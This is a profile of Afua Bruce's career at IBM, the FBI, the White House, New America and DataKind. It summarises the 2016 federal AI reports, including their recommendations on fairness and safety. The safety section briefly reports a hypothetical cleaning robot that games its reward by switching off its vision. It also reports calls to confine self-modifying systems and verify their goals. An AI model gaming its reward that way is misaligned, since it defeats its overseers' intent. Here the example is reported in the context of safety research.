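# Afua Bruce: from engineering and the FBI to public-interest technology

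## Who is Afua Bruce, and how did a software engineer come to work at the FBI?

Afua Bruce is an American computer engineer who has spent most of her career in government, nonprofits and consulting. She earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from Purdue University in 2005, wrote software at IBM for almost four years, and finished an MBA at the University of Michigan in 2011. She then joined the FBI. From 2015 to 2017 she was on assignment at the White House as executive director of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science and technology policy across federal agencies. She returned briefly to the FBI, then became director of engineering for the public-interest technology program at New America, a think tank in Washington. In February 2020 she became chief program officer at DataKind, a nonprofit that brings data science to other nonprofits (Purdue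 ECE, 2020). She stayed about two years, published *The Tech That Comes Next* with Amy Sample Ward in March 2022, and now runs her own consulting firm, ANB Advisory Group.

Bruce says that ten people asked to define public-interest technology would probably give ten to fifteen definitions. In *Prioritizing Public Interest with Afua Bruce*, a 2026 interview on the podcast Pondering AI, she defines it as work where technology, people and policy meet. This work deliberately combines technical and non-technical expertise, and it puts people and justice at the centre of the products it delivers.

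She added that outsiders tend to think the problems are easy, and gave the example of a service that has to be available to anyone at any hour, on any quality of broadband, without ever going down. She also disagrees with people she has met in meetings who were certain that fixing either the technology or the policy would solve everything.

When Bruce left Purdue, she expected to start on the technical side of a large company like IBM and work her way up to executive. Most of what follows about how that plan changed comes from interviews she gave years later, or from profiles by universities and employers that had reason to be proud of her. The accounts agree on the main facts. They seem to differ on how long she was at the FBI, but only because they count the time differently.

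### Purdue and IBM

Bruce's parents emigrated from Ghana, and both worked in the sciences, according to Forté Foundation's *From IBM, the White House, and FBI to New America*. She lived in about nine states as a child, and in Fort Wayne, Indiana, during high school. Mathematics was usually her favourite subject. A preview weekend with Purdue's Minority Engineering Program persuaded her that she would fit in there.

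In Purdue University's *Purdue alumna honored in Smithsonian IF/THEN exhibit among 120 women in STEM*, Bruce recalls that in her second year she sometimes could not see why engineering theory mattered. A student placement at IBM, which she kept throughout her undergraduate years, showed her how engineers used it. She also joined EPICS, a Purdue program in which students solve problems for community organisations. Her team worked with a nonprofit in nearby Lafayette, and there she first saw engineering and community service combined. She had no idea then how anyone could do such work full-time, and she was in her late thirties before she found a role model who, like her, was a Black woman engineer in public-interest technology.

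She had minored in business alongside engineering, thinking she would get an MBA part time after a few years of work. Then IBM hired her as a software engineer, and she found that she loved coding. The MBA might have remained only an idea if her team had been building something else. Her fullest account of these years is *Combining Understanding of Technology and Management to Better Serve End Users*, an interview with the Consortium for Graduate Study in Management, which supported her through business school. In it, she says she worked on an internal project management tool. Its users were IBM's own project managers, so she spent a lot of time with them and became interested in their work. She got to shadow some managers and found that interesting too.

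She thought the most effective people she observed knew enough about the technology to ask engineers hard questions about a product, and enough about business to set a strategy and help launch it. In her view, a strong manager lets engineers do their own thinking and improves the organisation's systems, processes and finances so that they can focus on engineering. "I wanted to fill that role," she said.

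Bruce was speaking to an organisation that supports MBA students, which had asked what her MBA had been good for, and this may have influenced her answer. She told much the same story in 2026 to Pondering AI, whose interviewer had no stake in business schools. She said IBM had taught her the discipline of writing and delivering a lot of code, and what good management looks like. She had worked between the engineers, the technical sales team and the release managers, so she saw several parts of the business at once.

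### The MBA

Bruce was looking for a change within IBM when she initially applied for an evening master of science in technology commercialization at the University of Texas at Austin. The application involved the GMAT, the standard admission test for business schools. She did really well on it, and a mentor suggested that she pursue a full-time MBA instead, which she decided to do.

The Texas degree was already partly a business course, since commercialization means getting inventions to market, so choosing Michigan was only partly a choice of business over technology. The two programs probably differed more in the commitment they required. She could have fitted evening classes around her job, whereas Michigan meant a leave of absence from IBM. She told the Consortium for Graduate Study in Management that she likes building things and creating whole systems, and business gave her another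 way to do that, so her reasons for pairing the two subjects had little to do with leaving engineering.

Bruce planned to return to IBM with her new degree. She and her classmates at Michigan spent hours worrying about the perfect job to set up the perfect career, and she later told the Forté Foundation that she wished she had known it was okay to relax.

### The Special Advisor Program

The FBI recruited at Michigan and contacted Bruce, who said she wasn't interested. When the recruiters tried again, she heard them out and concluded that the bureau would let her combine her technical and business skills on work she could not do anywhere else. In *The Unlikely Journey of a Civic-Minded Tech Ninja* (2021), an episode of the careers podcast On the Job, she says no one expected her move from IBM to the FBI.

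The job on offer was management consulting inside the FBI, not investigation. By Bruce's account, the bureau's Special Advisor Program hires "a handful" of new MBAs from leading business schools each year. Rice Business' *FBI Special Advisor Program Virtual Information Session* (2024) describes a full-time program of internal consulting and rotation, in which advisors work directly with FBI executives on projects across the organisation. An FBI recruiting notice mentions placements in divisions including Finance, Counterterrorism and human resources. Applicants must be US citizens and qualify for a security clearance, and the notice rules out summer internships because of the effort the background checks take.

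The best explanation for why the FBI wanted MBAs comes from a profile of Jonathan Spielman, another special advisor, who was at the bureau when Bruce arrived. *My Son, the Investigator*, published in Jewish Action in spring 2012, traces the demand to the attacks of September 11, 2001. Field offices in Phoenix and Minneapolis had each picked up important clues to the plot, but neither knew what the other had. After the attacks, the FBI doubled the number of agents working on national security and tripled its number of analysts. As it grew and changed its mission, it had trouble with internal processes, planning and performance measurement, so it went to business and public policy schools for people who could help.

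David Schlendorf, who had spent his early FBI years in finance and resource planning, created the program, according to Tickle the Wire's *David Schlendorf Named Associate Executive Assistant Director*.

Spielman's assignments give a fair idea of the work Bruce could expect. In three years he had worked on human resources, information technology and managing critical records. By then he was overseeing a process that showed headquarters and local leaders how well each branch knew its territory and where its investigations were strong or weak. The recruiting notices date from well after Bruce joined, and the program may have changed by then, but they closely match Spielman's description from Bruce's time.

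### What she did at the bureau

Before she went to the White House, Bruce was a special advisor, project manager, and chief of executive staff for science and technology. New America's staff biography, *Afua Bruce*, says that she led efforts to solve data problems, manage technical projects, improve processes and bring about strategic change for the bureau's engineering, laboratory and financial programs.

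Much of this work was in the FBI's Science and Technology Branch. Security Magazine's *Darrin E. Jones Named Executive Assistant Director*, a notice about a later head of the branch, lists three divisions under it: the Laboratory, Operational Technology, and Criminal Justice Information Services, which keeps the FBI's fingerprint records and runs background checks on gun buyers. Bruce's boss used to compare the branch to Q, the inventor who supplies James Bond with gadgets, because the bureau built and tested what she called "the fun toys" there.

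Bruce probably worked on the plans, projects and processes around the FBI's forensic and identification systems, while the bureau's technical staff built the systems themselves. The host of On the Job refers to "her work on forensics technology" and to improving fingerprint technology and the systems for gun background checks, but the same episode describes her as working in strategy and program management. Bruce says she got to see how technology supports the work of agents. When people asked whether she carried a gun, she liked to quote a fellow special advisor who said that their weapons were Excel and PowerPoint. The New America biography lists only management tasks and data problems.

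Her impact at the FBI is harder to judge because neither the podcast nor the biography names a particular project or gives a figure for time or money saved. Some of this detail may be missing because, as she pointed out, part of the FBI's work can't be discussed. According to the host, she saw some of what she had worked on get attention from upper management and even on the news. When she described the work's value, she spoke of its purpose, which was to keep Americans, and children in particular, safe. The conversation does not cover civil-liberties criticism of FBI technology.

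Bruce told the podcast that it felt great to say she worked for the FBI. In an interview for *Carrying a Legacy, Leading the Field*, Code for America's series on people in government technology, she said she was "hooked" once she realised that she could use both her engineering and management skills to serve her country.

Working at the FBI also seems to have pushed her toward policy. All Tech Is Human's *How Afua Bruce is Helping to Co-Create a Better Tech Future* quotes her as saying that the FBI showed her "how intertwined technology, policy, and society are" and that she wanted to do more work where they meet. In her interviews, this is the closest she comes to explaining how her later career began, though she was looking back after a decade or more, and people tend to see a clearer direction in their past than they saw at the time.

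Bruce said in TheBridge's *Community connecting tech, policy and politics* that she had watched FBI agents close investigations that took years, working through changes of leadership and administrative chores while other cases opened and closed. She thinks people in technology policy could use some of that patience, because they are often tempted to chase the newest thing and leave a duller project unfinished.

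She is also rather blunt about other MBAs. She told the Consortium for Graduate Study in Management that those who enter government thinking they already know everything will fail, and can do damage by disrupting processes that people there depend on. In her view, the degree is useful only when combined with respect for those who have spent years learning their subject, and the newcomer's job is to make their work simpler or more efficient. She had admired this approach in the good managers at IBM, and she now held herself to it.

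### How long she was there

Purdue University says Bruce spent four years at the FBI, while Bruce says she was an FBI employee for "about six and a half years". Both figures can be right if her time at the White House counts as FBI employment, which is how she appears to count it. Four years from 2011 end in 2015, and the White House post, which On the Job calls a two-year assignment, ends in 2017. She then returned briefly to the bureau, so she probably left for good around the end of 2017 or the beginning of 2018. Shorter accounts of her career, including some of her own, skip this return and go straight from the White House to a think tank, which makes it look as though she quit the bureau in 2015.

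## What did she do at the White House, and what was her part in the 2016 AI reports?

Bruce was executive director of the National Science and Technology Council, on assignment from the FBI. The council coordinates through committees, and in 2016 it had five: environment, homeland and national security, science and technology education, science, and technology. Agency officials sat on subcommittees and working groups under each committee.

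The director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which Congress set up in 1976 to advise the president, also manages the council. John Holdren was the director in Bruce's time, and her own post was in OSTP too.

Bruce told the Consortium for Graduate Study in Management that one of the council's main functions was to produce reports on subjects from cybersecurity to soil health. She brought together scientists, executives and budget experts from across government to write them. She then often coordinated review and approval of the drafts with presidential appointees, whose agreement a government-wide document needs.

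By her count, the council published nearly 50 documents while she was there, or about two a month over two years. New America's biography credits her with overseeing 100 interagency working groups. That probably meant coordinating their work, since one person could hardly direct the substance of so many groups. Both figures come from Bruce or an employer, and they indicate her workload but not what the documents achieved.

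### How the council produced two AI documents

On May 3, 2016, the White House announced the Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which it placed under the council's Committee on Technology. The council published two documents on AI about five months later. The subcommittee's co-chairs were Ed Felten, the deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris, a senior scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Its members came from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA, NASA and the Social Security Administration, and from seven offices within the Executive Office of the President.

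Garris's *National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides, gives the timetable. OSTP and its partners held five public workshops between May 24 and July 7, in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York, and OSTP received 161 written comments after asking for them. From May to September, the subcommittee drafted its policy report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Committee on Technology reviewed the draft and agreed with it, and Holdren and Megan Smith, the US chief technology officer, signed the cover letter.

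A separate task force wrote the research plan. In June the AI subcommittee asked the National Science and Technology Council's subcommittee on Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) to produce a strategy for federally funded AI research. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, who ran a research agency for the intelligence services, co-chaired the task force. It finished the council's plan, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), in time for it to come out with the policy report in October. Garris lists sixteen agencies and offices that gave input or approval, including the FBI.

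### Was Bruce an author?

Both documents list Bruce on the council's leadership page as staff, with the title of executive director, under Holdren as chair. She is not among the AI subcommittee's listed officers, the task force's members, or the 17 additional contributors whom the task force thanked for helping to write, edit and review the research plan.

Some bibliographies nevertheless cite her as a co-author. One on a Syracuse University website credits the policy report to Holdren and Bruce (2016). The report names no authors, so whoever wrote the citation probably took the first two people on the leadership page. The reference list in *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), by Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, instead credits Holdren and Smith, with their names slightly scrambled.

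The executive director of the National Science and Technology Council is not necessarily an author of its reports. The council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), a later edition of the research plan, has a separate list of 27 people under the heading "Writing Team", and Kei Koizumi, the acting executive director at the time, is not among them.

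Bruce may still have contributed to the text, because the policy report's acknowledgments thank OSTP staff in general. Presumably she did her usual job of convening people and steering drafts through approval. She told the Consortium for Graduate Study in Management that the policy report was among the most interesting reports of her time at the White House, along with one on the federal science workforce and the annual report of the Social and Behavioral Sciences Team, but she did not describe her work on it. The opinions in both documents belong to the groups that wrote and approved them, and nothing shows which of those opinions she shared.

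### What the subcommittee recommended

The policy report has 23 recommendations. The subcommittee wanted agencies to release more data for training AI and to include senior technical experts when writing rules for AI products. It asked for more public money for basic research, because a company that funds such research pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone. It said officials should first check whether existing rules already covered a risk, and adapt them if they did not. It also asked for a follow-up study of AI and jobs, which OSTP published that December, and for a single government-wide policy on autonomous weapons.

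In its first recommendation, the subcommittee encouraged social justice and public policy organisations with little experience of data science to consider working with AI researchers. This resembles the work of DataKind, which Bruce later joined, though there is no sign that the recommendation was hers.

The National Science and Technology Council's research plan has seven strategies, including long-term research, collaboration between people and AI, ethics, safety, and shared data for training and testing. The government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the task force wanted future money to go where industry was unlikely to invest. The NITRD co-chairs explained in the plan's introductory letter that agencies would coordinate with one another while keeping to their own priorities and budgets, and the plan did not prescribe what any agency should study.

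### Fairness

The subcommittee argued that an algorithm can be biased even if its developers are not. It used an example from the researcher Moritz Hardt, in which a company trains a model to tell real names from false ones. The model may learn to treat a first name as suspicious if nobody else in the data has it, since people who invent names often choose fanciful ones. This rule could work well across the whole population. But an ethnic group with its own first names will have more names that occur only once if the group is small, so the model will wrongly flag more of its members. This can happen even when the data represent the population accurately and nobody has treated the group differently.

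The subcommittee also discussed ProPublica's evidence of racial bias in a commercial risk score that some judges used, and a photo-captioning model that had labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla". The model's high overall accuracy in testing had hidden the problem. Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued at a workshop that developers should list the bad outcomes they could think of and build a specialised test for each.

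Two of the recommendations follow from this. Agencies that use AI to make important decisions about individuals should have evidence that the systems are effective and fair, and they should check that state and local governments buying such systems with federal grants have that evidence too. Neither recommendation included a standard that systems had to meet or a consequence for failing to meet it.

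The task force was less sure of the solution. It wanted researchers to design systems whose decisions people could inspect for bias, but it left open how far engineers could build fairness into those systems.

### Safety and superintelligence

The subcommittee said developers should not deploy a system unless they can be justifiably confident that it is safe and controllable. It worried most about moving systems from the laboratory, where conditions are predictable, to the outside world. It quoted at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the Pittsburgh workshop and is now Anthropic's chief executive. The paper gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so might switch off its own vision instead of cleaning the room. The subcommittee wanted AI developers to learn from engineers who build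 aircraft, bridges and power plants, and to turn AI safety into a mature branch of engineering.

In one paragraph of the research plan, the task force considered systems that might eventually rewrite large parts of their own software. It called for research on how to check that such a system still pursued its designers' original goals, how to confine it during evaluation, and how a system could infer what its users value. It also wanted values that would provably survive the system's changes to itself.

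The Committee on Technology agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, was at least decades away. It therefore thought concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It reasoned that the government should do almost the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. The government should deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on the longer-term ones.

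This argument is sensible if there is plenty of time, because work on present problems builds skills for later ones. It is much weaker if progress is fast, because a government may then need rules that its current experience would not lead it to write.

The timetable now looks too slow. When the subcommittee asked researchers which milestones might show that general AI was getting closer, they most often mentioned transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. Its example was a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then learn much more quickly to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. A single chatbot can now do all three. To its credit, the subcommittee also reported a survey in which half of AI researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more, and it asked the government to keep monitoring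 progress.

Official language has changed. In September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order has "The Era of Super Intelligence" in its title.

### Bundy's review

Bundy reviewed the policy report in November 2016, a month after it came out. He recommended it to anyone who wanted a balanced account of AI and its effects, and thought it brought "a note of sanity" to an overexcited debate. He approved of setting aside the Singularity, the idea that AI will surpass human intelligence and displace people as the dominant species. He saw no sign that progress toward general AI would speed up in the foreseeable future, so he shared the committee's optimism about how much time there was.

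Bundy's main complaint was that the report avoided some of the harder questions. He argued that a doctor cannot responsibly accept a machine's diagnosis without some explanation of the reasoning, and he found no discussion of how to provide one. That is a fair criticism of the policy report, which has little on the subject beyond a mention of research into more interpretable models. But the task force made explainability a research priority in the companion plan, using much the same medical example.

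Bundy's criticism about privacy was stronger. The subcommittee wanted the government to collect richer data and added only briefly that this should be consistent with consumer privacy. Bundy wanted it to address the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google were gathering. He also thought it had missed that AI might disrupt work faster than society adjusts. He expected job losses to exceed new jobs at first, possibly by a lot, and noted predictions that professionals would be affected as well as low-skilled workers.

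### What became of the research plan

The next two administrations built on the 2016 research plan. NITRD's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), an update from President Trump's first term, reports feedback from universities, companies and nonprofits that every part of the 2016 plan was still relevant, but that trustworthy AI and partnerships with the private sector needed more attention. The Biden administration's 2023 update kept the eight existing strategies and added a ninth, on international collaboration.

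In April 2025 the second Trump administration asked the public in a Federal Register notice (2025) how the 2023 version "can be rewritten". According to NITRD, the new plan would cover the next three to five years. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in the AGORA document archive, also called for a new research plan. The American Institute of Physics reported in its policy news that the likely priorities included making AI systems easier to interpret and control, which the 2016 task force had also wanted.

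The replacement had probably not appeared by the autumn of 2026. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP "still owes an AI plan", which may be this one. The White House's list of OSTP announcements from late May to the end of October does not include the replacement. A delay would not be unusual, because the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted only seven of the Action Plan's 103 recommendations as having a completed public output by late August.

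## What did she do at New America and DataKind?

Bruce enjoyed the FBI but wanted a new job that would combine engineering, government, nonprofits and policy. She found it in New America's Public Interest Technology program, where she was director of engineering and later a fellow. In her interview with Code for America, she described the job as "leading" the program. Her title was narrower, but according to a biography from the Belfer Center at Harvard, she oversaw the program's projects on criminal justice reform, foster care, immigration and the opioid epidemic.

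She told the Consortium for Graduate Study in Management that the program did two kinds of work, one of which was "tech-informed policy development". She said policymakers traditionally sit in a room, write a report, make a policy and move on. New America wanted them to work more like a good software team, which tries something, learns from its users and revises it. It also wanted technologists involved from the start, to ask how an agency would carry out a policy and how the policy would affect people's privacy.

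She called the other kind "policy-informed tech development". Speaking as an engineer herself, she said engineers sometimes focus so much on the technology that they forget its ethical and social effects. In her view, anyone who designs technology is in effect designing policies that affect people's lives, especially when the law has not kept up.

### Foster care in Rhode Island

One of her two main examples involved hardly any technology. Rhode Island has to license families before they can foster. In 2018 this often took more than a year, and every application was on paper. New America's *Rhode Island's Unconventional Approach to Foster Care* (2018) describes staff at the state's Department of Children, Youth and Families (DCYF) trying to match a cat's medical records to the right family's folder, because foster families' pets need up-to-date vaccinations. Some families gave up before they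 took in a child.

DCYF decided to get waiting families through as many of the remaining steps as possible in one weekend in March 2018. It took fingerprints for background checks, ran training classes, and had a doctor give free physical exams. The only software it used was an Excel spreadsheet. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the weekend would count for 16 to 20 of the 30 training hours, which normally took ten weeks, and that two foundations were giving $95,000. The Associated Press says about 200 families attended, and New America says 174 completed the weekend.

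That comes to roughly $550 in grants for each family that finished, not counting staff time, which seems like a good use of the money. But some families that finished the weekend may still have had training hours to complete before they could get a licence.

The state ran the event, and Bruce said only that New America "supported" the planning and hosting. Her own part was probably small. She left the FBI around the turn of the year, and the governor had announced the weekend by January 12, so she most likely joined a project already well under way.

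Many of the families compared the weekend to summer camp and were glad to meet others they could turn to for support. Bruce and New America hoped these connections would lead the families to foster for longer. A former chief technology officer at the Department of Veterans Affairs, who wrote the New America article, pointed out that the online form other technologists kept suggesting would not have brought the families together.

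*Improving Child Welfare*, from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, describes a project with New America's program that brought together 15 states and counties working on foster care.

The weekend's long-term effect on Rhode Island is harder to judge because the state soon changed its system. In 2018 it decided that private agencies would handle all foster families who were not relatives of the child, according to Rhode Island DCYF (2022). In 2019 it faced another "extensive backlog", this time of relatives without licences. Family Service of Rhode Island, which works with foster families, has since reported that the number of licensed homes is shrinking. The weekend helped willing families who were already waiting, but the state also needs a steady supply of new ones.

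### Youth diversion in Los Angeles

Bruce's other example was about the data kept by the Division of Youth Diversion and Development, which Los Angeles County set up in 2017. The division lets police send young people to a community organisation instead of arresting them, and those who complete the program avoid a permanent arrest record. But the division has to keep its own records, which could also harm a young person if they leaked or another agency misused them.

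New America placed a fellow, Lauren Greenawalt, in the division full time for a year. Greenawalt and Taylor Schooley, the division's research and policy manager, explain in *Planning an Ethical Data Strategy for Justice Transformation* how the division arrived at its data principles. In spring 2018 New America's team held an open session at the division's annual conference and also interviewed county leaders, police, service providers and advocates. The division and UCLA's law school ran workgroups on the more complicated questions, such as what the providers should share with police. New America's team then wrote a draft, which the division sent out for comment and revised before publishing.

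The division made four commitments: to protect young people from the risks of data, to use data to bring about meaningful change for them, to respect their ownership of their data, and to answer to the community for its decisions. These commitments include more specific promises, such as that the division must tell young people how it might use their data and prevent government agencies from using diversion records to reduce their opportunities.

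Greenawalt and Schooley also wanted diversion programs to watch for net-widening, which happens when police refer young people they would not otherwise have arrested. A program meant to keep children out of the justice system then draws more of them in. Warning signs include many referrals for offences that seldom led to an arrest before, and referrals that come many months after the alleged offence.

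They were also worried about racial inequality. Youth incarceration in the United States fell by 54 percent between 2001 and 2015, but racial and ethnic disparities grew by about 22 percent. To find out whether diversion is making these disparities worse, the division has to record the race of the young people it helps, along with other details that it would be safer not to hold. The principles give the division a consistent way to handle this conflict, though they do not remove it.

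By the time New America published the toolkit in October 2019, the county had hired Greenawalt to continue the work. The commitments have outlasted the division and appear on the Los Angeles County Department of Youth Development's *Coordination & Innovation* page. According to its *Data & Reports* page, the department publishes diversion figures every quarter, and a consulting firm has evaluated the program's outcomes, fairness and costs. Such figures can show how well diversion works, but hardly how much the principles contributed. Bruce oversaw projects like this one, while Greenawalt did the daily work.

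### The university network

Bruce also supervised the Public Interest Technology University Network (PIT-UN), whose member universities train students for public-interest technology. She told Code for America that helping to launch it was one of the things she was most proud of.

PIT-UN started in 2019 with 21 members, backed by the Ford and Hewlett foundations and managed by New America, according to the Ford Foundation's *Higher education, philanthropy and public policy sectors unite in new push*. In Siegel Family Endowment's *Public Interest Technology University Network* (2023), Andreen Soley, the network's director, explains that professors were already doing this work but had trouble finding one another and coordinating. Only senior leaders could get a course listed in several departments or have public-interest projects count toward tenure, so Soley and her colleagues went to university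 presidents and provosts. Soley's account does not mention Bruce, so it is hard to separate her share of the work from Soley's.

The network had 36 members in February 2020, the month Bruce moved to DataKind, according to New America (2020). By 2023 it had 63 members and had awarded more than $15 million to over 145 projects. It then paused expansion until 2025 to concentrate on its existing members. Soley thought these numbers were only a partial measure of the network's progress. She also wanted universities to offer degrees and courses in the field, and students to call themselves public interest technologists.

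PIT-UN's 2024 grant round was just under $1 million for ten projects, according to New America's *The Public Interest Technology University Network*, down from an average of about $3 million a year before that. But in 2026 the network was still inviting universities to join for the 2026–27 academic year. The New Venture Fund, a nonprofit, now handles its money. The 2026 membership forms don't give a total, so the figure of 63 may be out of date.

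### DataKind's health projects

Bruce joined DataKind just before the pandemic. She told On the Job that organisations trying to get people health care, housing or food do not always have time to invest in data systems. DataKind finds experts who volunteer to build these systems, usually in small teams. On one project in Kenya, a volunteer "data ambassador" led a project manager and five data experts. As chief program officer, Bruce was in charge of DataKind's products, volunteers and network of local chapters.

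DataKind's best-documented work during Bruce's time there was in frontline health, the care given by nurses and community health workers, who are often a patient's first contact with the health system. DataKind had launched the first projects in fall 2019, so she inherited them. Mitali Ayyangar, who managed these projects, says that DataKind consulted more than 100 health organisations and that 22 volunteers worked on the first four projects.

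Two of the four were with Medic Mobile, which makes software that community health workers use to record their visits. Officials often distrust these records, some of which contain obvious errors, such as negative ages for patients. Medic Mobile's forms already rejected some simple mistakes, but many others got through.

DataKind's *Engineering Scalable Data Quality Assessments for Frontline Health with Medic Mobile* describes a pilot in Siaya County, Kenya, where 2,126 health volunteers serve 204,855 households. DataKind's volunteers wrote more than 160 tests for health records, modeled on the automatic tests programmers run whenever they change a program to check that they haven't broken anything. Some tests compare two entries to catch errors such as a child born before its mother. Others look for statistical oddities, such as a thermometer that always reads too high. Administrators can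 then review the suspect records and see whether a particular error is becoming more common.

This work grew into the Data Observation Toolkit, which can check health workers' records close to the point where they enter the database. DataKind's *From Evidence to Action* summarises a study DataKind did for the toolkit, covering 7.7 million health encounters recorded by more than 4,000 workers. The study found that 40 percent of the workers had recorded implausible body temperatures, probably because of badly calibrated equipment, which retraining the workers would not fix. DataKind concluded that health systems needed continuous checks rather than occasional corrections.

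There is less evidence of what the tests did for health workers and patients. DataKind reported that Medic and its Kenyan partner needed fewer people to monitor the data and trusted it more, but gave no figures. It also cited a survey in which frontline health workers spent 56 percent of their time on patient records. The host of On the Job said that DataKind's systems had "drastically" reduced that time. The quality tests probably didn't reduce it, because someone still has to enter the data and now has to correct the errors too.

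A project with Riders for Health in Nigeria is better evidence of time saved. Riders for Health's couriers take medical samples to laboratories and fill in more than 1,500 paper records a day. Those records used to take 30 to 60 days to reach a database. DataKind's volunteers built a prototype that reads the handwriting, and Ayyangar says it could cut that delay to less than a day.

In the second Medic Mobile project, volunteers tried to predict which households were most at risk of a home birth, a newborn with danger signs, or a delay in getting care for a sick child. Ayyangar reported that the models were not accurate enough to use, and that their performance seemed to depend on how complete and accurate certain data were. The team passed this on to the people building the quality tests. DataKind deserves credit for publishing the failure, which is also a good reason to fix the data first.

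DataKind later joined a group helping Uganda's health ministry expand digital health services. DataKind describes the delivery of smartphones to 500 health workers in two districts. The toolkit would check these workers' records. Bruce also had projects in India in 2021, according to the podcast On the Job, which does not describe them separately.

### The trouble with short projects

Volunteers eventually leave, and a nonprofit that had no data scientists before may have nobody to maintain what they built. Short projects can also start from the wrong question, a criticism PIT-UN made of ordinary hackathons in its 2026 call for proposals. It wanted organisers to stop assuming that technology is the right response to a problem and treating political problems as matters of data or efficiency. It also asked for lasting results.

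PIT-UN was not writing about DataKind, whose health projects ran for months. But DataKind had already seen a related weakness in its own work. A project for one organisation did little for others with the same problem. DataKind (2021) calls its response Impact Practices. It picks a problem common to a whole sector and builds something that many organisations can use. The Rockefeller Foundation supported DataKind with $20 million over five years. Frontline health was the first effort under the new strategy, and after the pilot in Kenya, DataKind began adapting the tests for Lwala Community Alliance, a health organisation that uses different software.

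A bigger program does not by itself solve the maintenance problem. The most convincing solution came from Jacaranda Health, another Kenyan partner, which raised money to hire two data scientists to take over from the volunteers. Ayyangar says Jacaranda got the funding partly because of DataKind's work.

DataKind also tries to involve the people who will use its tools, under the principle "design with, not for". The pandemic made it harder to work with health workers directly, so DataKind relied more on what its partners heard from them. Ayyangar acknowledged that many of the most urgent needs in the pandemic had nothing to do with technology.

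### Other roles, and when she left

In November 2020, while at DataKind, Bruce was one of 29 volunteers on the Biden transition's review team for the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI. Purdue ECE reported that the transition had 39 such teams but did not say what she worked on.

In 2019 she also became an ambassador for the If/Then Initiative, which publicises women in science and engineering so that more girls will consider those careers. The organisers made life-size orange statues of the ambassadors from 3D scans and exhibited them in Dallas in 2021. Bruce's statue has a laptop at its side.

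She was still chief program officer when On the Job released its interview in June 2021. She probably left around the beginning of 2022, about two years after she joined. TechChange's *Improving Data Quality in Global Health* (2025) presented the Data Observation Toolkit as an open-source tool about three years after she left.

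## What does she advise and argue about responsible technology and AI?

After leaving DataKind, Bruce founded ANB Advisory Group, which advises organisations that build, use or pay for technology. She told All Tech Is Human that she helps funders design and run grant and investment programs, nonprofits with technical and organisational strategy, and companies build responsible products. She also gives talks and training. During a March 2023 residency, described in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Bellagio Residency*, she worked on a children's novel about how communities use AI. She names few clients in her interviews and gives little evidence of results, so it is hard to say how much difference her advice makes.

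Most of her biographies are undated, so it is also hard to tell which outside posts she still holds. The clearest case is from 2026, when she told Pondering AI that she sits on an advisory council for the nonprofit arm of Humane Intelligence, which tests generative AI systems.

She was probably a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center around 2022, because a biography from blackcomputeHER lists the fellowship alongside her consulting work. By March 2023 the Rockefeller Foundation listed only two university posts, adjunct professor at Carnegie Mellon and affiliate of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and Stanford's 2023–24 profile lists the same two. Undated biographies from Michigan's business school and the Interledger Foundation omit Carnegie Mellon, so she may have stopped teaching there. Both include her Berkman Klein affiliation and add that she is on the advisory council of the Center for Democracy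 and Technology, a digital rights group. Michigan also lists her as a board member of Black in AI, while Interledger instead lists her as a board member of Code the Dream.

### The Tech That Comes Next

Bruce wrote her book with Amy Sample Ward, who runs NTEN, a nonprofit that helps other nonprofits use technology. In *What is technology's role in our work to create an equitable world?*, the introduction on the book's website, they make their main claim, that the results of technology depend on who helps to develop it, who funds it and how people use it. Bruce likes to say that there is no river of technology where you can go and scoop up an algorithm. For every algorithm, somebody decided which problem to work on and what to leave out.

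In *The Tech That Comes Next*, Sample Ward and Bruce advise people to decide what they want before they choose a tool. They compare this to building a house. Builders start with a blueprint and a budget, and they don't measure their progress by how many nail guns they own. If a tool keeps causing accidents, they find another way to do the job.

The authors call technology "a tool and nothing more", but they also say that digital tools can cause harm even when a charity uses them for a good purpose, for example by taking data from people who get little in return or by shutting out people who cannot use them. Calling technology a tool could suggest that it is neutral, but the two ideas are consistent if a tool reflects the decisions of the people who made it.

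Much of the book is about what different groups should do. Sample Ward and Bruce want funders to pay for nonprofits to hire developers or work closely with them, so that somebody who knows the local problem can keep improving the software. They want technologists to explain their work plainly and to admit when a problem does not need a technical solution. They want policymakers to bring in technical experts, and communities to take part in developing and testing whatever is meant to help them. They deliberately offer no checklist, so readers have to learn much of the method from the case studies.

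### Rescuing Leftover Cuisine

One case study is about a charity that Robert Lee started in New York City to get surplus food to people who did not have enough. At first, volunteers walked to a restaurant at the end of the day, collected the leftovers, and walked or biked them to neighbours in need. When the charity wanted to expand, it worked with a consulting company to build a platform.

The consultants let volunteers, community members and restaurant owners request features, rather than talking to one or two people at the charity and designing the rest themselves. People could follow their requests through the process and see whether the project had adopted them, and why. This is participatory design, in which the people who will use a product help to design it.

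Bruce thinks technologists often read about a group of strangers, build something for them, and are shocked when nobody wants it. She compares this to how she used to plan family holidays. She would research the destination alone and make an "immaculate" spreadsheet of activities and tickets, and was then surprised when her relatives complained. She now asks them for requests first.

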